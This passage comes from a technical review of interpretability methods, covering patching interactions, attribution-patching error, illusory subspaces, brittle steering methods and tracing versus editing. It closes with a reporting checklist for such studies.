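| Patch A, hold B at its clean value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
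| Patch both | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

Single-site data cannot distinguish these mechanisms, however much we collect. But once A has changed, moving $b$ from 0 to 2 adds 4 under the first mechanism and 6 under the second.

In real networks, Kadu and colleagues found that single-site patching always had some sensitivity to the interactions they considered, but was often a weak test of them. They analysed 185 runs of GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each with a different combination of prompt, random seed and pair of attention blocks. In 171 of the runs, the interaction that single-site patching should miss was more than ten times as visible (in mean square) when they patched both sites. The analysis shows how easily an experiment could detect such an interaction, not whether the models contain one. They also designed the analysis after inspecting the data.

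A direct test needs four measurements. If $Y(a,b)$ is the outcome with the two outputs set to $a$ and $b$, and 0 stands for a site's clean output, then

$$T(a,b) = \bigl[Y(a,b) - Y(a,0)\bigr] - \bigl[Y(0,b) - Y(0,0)\bigr].$$

The contrast $T$ is zero if B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed. In the example above, it is 0 for the first mechanism and 2 for the second. In the table of duplicate and dependent sites, it is −4 if either site alone is enough, 0 if their effects add, and 4 if both are needed.

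Kadu and colleagues measured how much changing an S-Inhibition head in GPT-2 Small alters the effect of a Name Mover head. In the median run, the Name Mover's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. The largest change within each run had a median of 17.4%. In a preregistered replication on 24 new prompts, the change met both criteria for being small in all eight sentence templates. A comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their changes were too close to numerical noise. The test also forced the Name Mover's output, so it doesn't show whether the S-Inhibition head changes what the Name Mover writes.

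This near-additivity may not extend to confidence. Entropy neurons act through the final normalisation, so they scale the logits, whereas most components add to them. Suppose a head raises a logit difference from 2 to 4, and an entropy neuron halves all the logits. The head adds 2 to the difference when the neuron is off but only 1 when it is on. A study of confidence should therefore measure $T$ before adding up the effects of components.

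### Errors in gradient estimates

Attribution patching adds approximation error to these problems, because it treats the outcome as linear. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, break the true effect of changing an activation by $\delta$ into three parts:

$$\Delta = g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}Q\,\delta + \text{remainder}.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $Q$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. Attribution patching keeps only the gradient term.

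In tests on three models, most of the error in the estimates came from the way later layers respond, rather than from curvature at the patched component. Curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Correcting the estimates with local curvature alone produced errors of more than 750%.

Their own correction adds the second part, at the cost of one more backward pass. They also turn it into a reliability score,

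$$R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}Q\,\delta|}{2\,|g\cdot\delta|}.$$

If the gradient gives an estimate of 0.2 and the second part is 0.3, the corrected estimate is 0.5. The score is 1.5, which is a sign that the original estimate was unreliable. The correction can overshoot when the patch makes a large change, so another version splits the change into five smaller steps and corrects each one. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

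| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The five-step correction works very well on names in two of the models, but it leaves large errors on factual questions, which many confidence studies use. According to the paper's text, the one-step correction reduces the error for attention heads by 72% to 90%, but most of the reductions in its table are smaller.

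Errors of this size can change which components a study identifies. One GPT-2 head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th. Its reliability score was 1.32. In Pythia 410M, flagging every estimate with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off, so the score works better for deciding what to recheck than for deciding what to discard.

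Zhang and Wang measured log-probability, but the correction should be particularly useful for entropy. When probability is split evenly between two tokens, the gradient of entropy with respect to their logit difference is zero and the second derivative is −0.25. If a patch changes the difference by 1, the corrected estimate is a fall of 0.125 nats, close to the true fall of 0.111.

### Directions that work only when patched

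Some studies patch only one direction in an activation. Researchers often find this direction with distributed alignment search, which trains the direction so that patching it has the desired effect on the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows that the search can succeed in a component that plays no part in the original computation.

Makelov and colleagues describe a toy network with three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units have the values $(x, 0, x)$ and the output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, so the output is $x$ and comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but can't affect the output. They call the second unit dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero.

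Patching the direction that combines the first two units equally, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $0 \times 3 + 2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 5$, which matches the run with input 5. The third unit, which normally carries the answer, hasn't changed. The output changed because the difference between the runs in the first unit caused the patch to activate the second.

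Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small on the task with Mary and John. They trained one direction in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream to make the model choose the wrong name. In the table, a reduction of more than 100% means the wrong name scores higher than the correct one on average.

| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
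|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that can't reach the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the Name Movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction inside the MLP substantially reduced the model's preference for the right name, although patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. After the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, a search could find a direction with an even stronger effect. The residual-stream direction passed the same tests, so distributed alignment search can also find directions that the model really uses.

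Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that such results reflect how networks represent information. Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers. They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. In the toy network, for example, the third unit is plainly the right answer, but removing the part of its direction that the output weights ignore cuts its effect by 80%, so the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5. They consider a flip rate of 4.2% a failure to find any relevant structure, because distributed alignment search often scores much higher in their own work.

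The objection weakens the test that removes part of a direction, but not the comparison with the whole MLP. If the MLP normally carried the information, patching all of it should have moved the output towards the wrong name, unless its other parts cancelled the effect. Whether a pathway is normally dormant matters to someone asking where the model usually sets its confidence, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model.

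Entropy neurons work through directions that the unembedding ignores, so a test that discards those directions as disconnected from the output would discard a real mechanism. The test is safer inside an MLP, where the output weights act on the activations before any normalisation.

### Promising sites that fail on new cases

Searching many sites will usually turn up one that looks important. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran seven patching tests on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. They had the model answer multiple-choice questions with and without a false claim that an expert supported a wrong option. They then patched activations from the run without the claim into the run with it, and measured how far this restored the model's preference for the correct answer. If a site specifically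 carried the claim's influence, patching it should have helped more when the model had switched to the expert's answer than in matched cases where it hadn't.

Only one of the seven tests found such a difference. It scanned 144 combinations of layer and token position (six layers by 24 positions), using 33 changed cases and 33 controls. The difference was negative when Li and colleagues patched the best sites from the scan together, and also when they chose sites on some cases and tested them on others. If none of the 144 combinations had a real effect and all were independent, about seven would still pass a test at the 5% level. Neighbouring sites aren't independent, but some could still pass by chance.

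The negative results don't prove that no such site exists. Li and colleagues limited every recovery score to between 0 and 1, which hides when a patch overshoots or does harm. The gap between the two unpatched runs also varied between cases and sometimes had the opposite sign. Li and colleagues conclude only that their methods did not isolate a compact mechanism.

A finding from one model can also fail to hold in another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with roughly 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One method, DoLa, uses the logit lens to find the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's, measured by JSD. It then favours tokens whose probability has risen since that layer. This should help if factual knowledge emerges gradually in the later layers.

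DoLa raised the TruthfulQA score for true answers from 0.41 to 0.52 in the original Llama 7B and from 0.37 to 0.52 in Pythia 6.9B. It made no difference in Llama 3 8B and lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.46 in Qwen 2 72B. In the models that Da Silva and colleagues examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers began to rise at the same layer, so comparing the output with an earlier layer revealed little about which answer was true.

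The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, compress worked examples of a task into a vector and insert it into a new run. *Steering off Course* concludes that all three methods are extremely brittle across models and tasks. A layer number from one Llama or Gemma model is therefore at most a place to start searching in another model.

### Where a fact appears and where an edit works

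Researchers often edit a component to check whether a behaviour is located there, and treat a change in the behaviour as evidence that it is. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly. They ran causal tracing on each fact, then edited the weights of one MLP at a time to make the model output a false alternative.

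The tracing results were almost no help in predicting where editing would work. Tracing alone explained 1.6% of the variance in editing success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding tracing raised that to only 94.8%. At layer 6, the editing method's usual target, edits worked slightly less well on facts with stronger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13).

This is partly because there was little variation for tracing to explain. The method's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But tracing did no better with methods and goals that left more room for failure, including erasing a fact. It explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance.

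Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model gathers at other layers. Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, based on their proof that any patch along a single direction in an MLP has the same effect on the patched token as some simple edit to the MLP's weights. If the patch can work through a dormant pathway, the equivalent edit can too, even in a layer that doesn't normally supply the fact.

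*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about truthfulness. The researchers used a probe to find the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in Alpaca 7B, whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Editing these heads with a simple steering vector worked much better than editing 16 random heads, which seemed to confirm that the probe had found the right ones. But when the researchers trained the best possible edit for each set, the random heads often did just as well. Both sets came close to matching the results of fine-tuning the model's attention weights in all layers. The researchers also tested 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them were each enough on their own, and none of the five had scored highly on the probe.

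The heads chosen with the probe kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, so they may still have some connection to the model's knowledge. But the success of an edit was not evidence of that connection. Similarly, adding the calibration direction in Phi-2 improved calibration, which shows that changing those layers can change confidence, but not that those layers normally determine it.

### Failed replications and different questions

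Two results conflict only if they test the same claim, which generally requires the same model, similar prompts, the same intervention and the same outcome. By that standard, the finding from Li and colleagues' scan clearly failed to replicate, because later tests looked for the same effect in the same model. DoLa on Llama 7B is a milder case. The original study reported a score of 0.64 but had left out a softmax. The corrected score was 0.52, and the method still helped, but only about half as much.

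Tracing and editing can disagree because tracing identifies which activations carry a fact during a run, while editing tests where a change to the weights can alter the answer. DoLa's failure on Qwen 2, by contrast, limits how far the claim extends but doesn't overturn the result on Llama 7B.

When adding noise to a subject's embeddings and replacing the subject with another give different localisation maps, it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement is an artefact. Noise disturbs everything an embedding encodes, while a replacement changes only what differs between the two subjects, so the maps needn't agree. But if noise also disrupts later attention heads, part of the disagreement is an artefact.

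Most of the conflicting results on confidence and reworded prompts come from different tests. For example, patching and ablation disagree in Qwen2.5-7B, but either intervention can succeed where the other fails. The studies of the newline and the confidence digit differ in too many ways for either to refute the other. Repeating the newline swap in the Llama model that produced the digit result would be a more direct test.

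### A reporting checklist

The following checks combine recommendations from these studies with remedies for the problems they found.

1. State the claim before looking at the results. Specify the kind of confidence, and whether the claim is about what carries a signal, what the model needs, or where an edit works.
2. Print the clean and corrupted prompts and explain how their tokens line up. Zhang and Nanda recommend similar replacement words over noise, and trying more than one choice of words.
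3. Give the raw outcome for the clean, corrupted and patched runs alongside recovery. Readers can then spot small gaps, changes of sign and clipped scores. For entropy, add the logit difference or JSD.
4. Restore clean activations in the corrupted run and insert corrupted activations into the clean run. If the two disagree, patch the likely duplicates together.
5. Patch single layers first. If a window is necessary, compare its effect with the sum of the single-layer effects.
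6. Before predicting what two components do together, measure all four combinations. Kadu and colleagues also advise recording the activations each experiment reaches and estimating numerical noise by rerunning it with a different batch size.
7. For attribution patching, report the reliability score and confirm the main components with real patches. Include some low-ranked components, since the method can miss important ones.
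8. For a trained direction, compare its effect with that of patching the whole component. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where a dormant side route is less likely.
9. Choose sites on one set of prompts and test them on another, with matched controls. Report how many sites the search covered.
10. If an edit is part of the evidence, optimise edits at random sites just as thoroughly.
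11. Test several model families and report the ones where the method fails.
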